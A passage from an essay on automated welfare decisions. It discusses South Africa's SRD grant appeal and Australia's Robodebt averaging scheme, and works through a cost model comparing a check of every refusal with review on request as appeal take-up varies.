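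The government appealed. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the organisations that had brought the case said the databases had an error rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals against refusals failed. These are one side's figures, and a high rejection rate could mean that most appeals are unfounded. But if even a tenth of the appealed refusals were wrong, a tribunal that rejects 99% of appeals could correct at most one in ten of the wrong refusals.

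The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved its judgment and had not delivered it by 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About eight million people receive the SRD grant, and the government has postponed its plans for a permanent replacement until the court rules. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends an order of this kind, so for now the High Court's ruling is better evidence of how a judge may reason about automated vetting than of what the agency must do.

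### Robodebt and the burden of disproof

A refused applicant at least knows that she did not get what she asked for. Australia's Robodebt scheme instead claimed money from people who had received benefits years earlier, and left it to them to prove the claim wrong. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in a year by working 13 fortnights at $2,000 each, and correctly reported no income in the other 13, when she was on benefits. The software would have averaged the annual figure in her tax records to $1,000 a fortnight and flagged her as having concealed earnings while on benefits.

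Before the scheme, staff would often have asked her employer for the payroll records. Under the scheme, she received a letter directing her to a website where she could enter her income. If she did not respond, or no longer had the payslips, the government used the average to calculate a debt. A missing answer counted against her, as it did in Michigan's MiDAS system. The government collected about $750 million from some 380,000 people through the scheme.

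People could ask for a review and go to a tribunal, and some won. From 2017, tribunal members including the law professor Terry Carney held that an average did not prove a debt and that the government had to prove its own claim. The government neither appealed against these decisions nor applied them to anyone else. The tribunal did not publish them, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them. When Madeleine Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it and dropped the claim before the court could rule. The government did not concede that a debt based on averaging was invalid until November 2019, in the case of Deanna Amato.

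Individual reviews thus reached the right result for more than two years while the scheme kept making the same error. Requiring an official to approve each debt beforehand would not necessarily have prevented this, because the officials' superiors wanted the method used. But requiring the authority to collect evidence before claiming a debt would have helped people who never replied as much as those who appealed. Who bore the burden of proof probably mattered more here than whether a person was involved, because an authority that must prove a debt cannot treat the recipient's silence as proof.

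### How many people ask

The choice between checking every file and reviewing on request depends heavily on take-up, the share of people who ask for a review. Suppose a program issues 100,000 refusals, 4% of them are wrong, and each wrong refusal costs the person €1,500. The 4,000 people wrongly refused lose €6 million in total. An official can check every file for €15 each, which catches 40% of the errors, or review files on request for €60 each. Review on request catches 80% of the errors in the files reviewed, because the official has more time and the applicant explains what is wrong.

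The cost of review on request also depends on how many correctly refused people ask for it. The table compares two possibilities for each level of take-up. In one, correctly refused people ask as often as wrongly refused people. In the other, they ask a fifth as often, because many know they were not entitled to the money.

| Arrangement | Correctly refused people who ask | Files examined | Errors corrected | Losses avoided | Cost | Losses avoided minus cost |
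|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of every file | Not applicable | 100,000 | 1,600 | €2,400,000 | €1,500,000 | €900,000 |
| Review, 10% of wrongly refused people ask | 1,920 (2%) | 2,320 | 320 | €480,000 | €139,200 | €340,800 |
| Review, 10% of wrongly refused people ask | 9,600 (10%) | 10,000 | 320 | €480,000 | €600,000 | −€120,000 |
| Review, 50% of wrongly refused people ask | 9,600 (10%) | 11,600 | 1,600 | €2,400,000 | €696,000 | €1,704,000 |
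| Review, 50% of wrongly refused people ask | 48,000 (50%) | 50,000 | 1,600 | €2,400,000 | €3,000,000 | −€600,000 |

At 10% take-up, review on request corrects only a fifth as many errors as the cruder check of every file and leaves 3,680 people wrongly refused, although each review is twice as likely to catch an error. At 50%, both correct the same number of errors, and review is much cheaper if most correctly refused people don't request it. In general, the share of errors that review corrects is the take-up multiplied by the share reviewers catch in the cases they see. With these figures, review corrects more errors than checking every file only if take-up exceeds 50%.

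Whether review is worth its cost depends on who asks for it. Each review costs €60, and reviewing a wrong refusal avoids an average loss of €1,200 (80% of €1,500), so reviews pay for themselves if more than 5% of the people who ask were wrongly refused. If everyone is equally likely to ask, the share is only 4%, and reviews cost more than they save.

These figures overstate the benefit of review on request because they assume that a late correction is as good as an early one. Suppose that waiting costs each person €500 in late-rent charges or loan interest, which the authority never reimburses. At 50% take-up, the losses avoided then fall to €1.6 million, and the cheaper version of review does about as well as the full check. Checking first would do better if the wait were longer or the applicants poorer. However, even a few successful appeals can help everyone if the errors found have a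 common cause and the authority corrects the program, which the Australian government had the opportunity to do with Robodebt but did not.

Appeal rates are hard to find, partly because authorities publish the success rate of appeals more often than the share of refused people who appeal. The Supreme Court's figures in *Mathews* allow a rough estimate. Of the decisions that claimants took to a hearing, 58.6% were reversed, and such reversals amounted to 3.3% of all decisions against claimants. If both figures refer to the same group, fewer than 6% of claimants went as far as a hearing, although more would have asked for the simpler reconsideration that came before it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, studied Medicare Advantage, the private plans within America's public health insurance for older people. It found that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the plans' refusals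 to approve treatment in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

Both figures are much closer to 10% than to 50%, but the most important figure is the take-up among people who were wrongly refused, which neither measures. It could be higher, since those people have more reason to appeal. Take-up also depends on the procedure. The Court in *Mathews* expected most recipients to request a hearing if their benefits continued until it took place, and counted this as a cost. An authority could also raise take-up with a clear reason for the refusal, a telephone number that a person answers, and a form as short as the original application.

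The people who do not ask for a review are unlikely to be a random selection. Those who cannot read the notice, are ill or fear the authority may also be those who most need the €1,500. Mrs Ratatouille did ask, but nobody reviewed her case, so it would not have helped her if more people had asked. An authority that relies on review can find out how many wrongly refused people it misses only by investigating a random sample of uncontested refusals.
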